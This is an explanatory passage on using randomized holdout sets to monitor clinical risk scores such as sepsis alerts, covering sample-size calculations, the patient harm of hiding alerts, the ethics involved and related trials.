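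A holdout set needs enough patients to show whether responses are changing the outcomes. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, derive a minimum sample size for a test that assigns predictions at random. In a simple case, each group needs about 3.84 × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² patients, where *p* is the average outcome rate and *d* is the difference between the groups. Applied to hidden and visible alerts, this gives about 120 patients per group if the PPV is 25% with alerts hidden and 15% with them visible, or about 540 if it is 25% and 20%. With samples of this size, the test would detect the difference only about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 250 or 1,090 patients per group, respectively. A small difference may be impossible to detect in practice, which Gower-Winter and Krempl call a region of indistinguishability. The distortion is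 hardest to detect where clinicians respond least, because it is smallest there.

Hiding fewer alerts harms fewer patients but makes the study take longer. The next table is based on an assumed 40% response rate, 58 flagged patients a day and an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 25% and 20%.

| Share of alerts hidden | Alerts hidden | Time needed | Preventable deteriorations among hidden alerts |
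|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1,090 | 38 days | About 55 |
| One in ten | 640 | 111 days | About 32 |

Whether those deteriorations are acceptable is an ethical question. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that it can be unethical not to have a holdout set, because the alternative is a less accurate score for everyone. Under their assumptions, the total harm from a holdout policy grows with the two-thirds power of the population, so eight times as many patients would mean only about four times the harm. The harm from leaving a score to drift grows in direct proportion to the population. Their main example, a score for a complication of pregnancy, allows months for treatment. Sepsis can kill within hours, so hiding an alert that doctors are confident will help is much harder to justify. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes the difficulty of using holdout sets for medical models and reviews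 methods that monitor the affected data instead.

Randomization can either speed up or slow down the detection of a failing model. In simulations of a readmission model, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that randomization sped up detection when accuracy changed for patients receiving the less common treatment, because more patients then received it. It slowed detection when accuracy changed for patients receiving the more common treatment. A method that ignored treatment was sometimes the fastest to detect a problem and sometimes among the slowest.

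The Stanford and SEPTIC trials withheld alerts at random, so hospitals already have some holdout data. *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (2026) reports a trial that randomized the response instead of the alert. A live machine-learning score identified patients at high risk of kidney injury, and some were randomly assigned to an early visit from a kidney specialist. Kidney injury developed in 38.9% of the patients, with no significant difference between the groups. Doctors followed few of the specialists' recommendations, so the response probably did little to distort the score's measured accuracy.

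A hospital could reduce the harm by hiding alerts only for patients just above the threshold. These patients have the lowest risk of those who trigger an alert, so hiding one of their alerts should usually do less harm, and a slightly higher threshold would exclude them. Comparing their outcomes with those of similar patients whose alerts staff saw would also show how many events the alerts prevent, which matters more to the choice of threshold than a corrected PPV.
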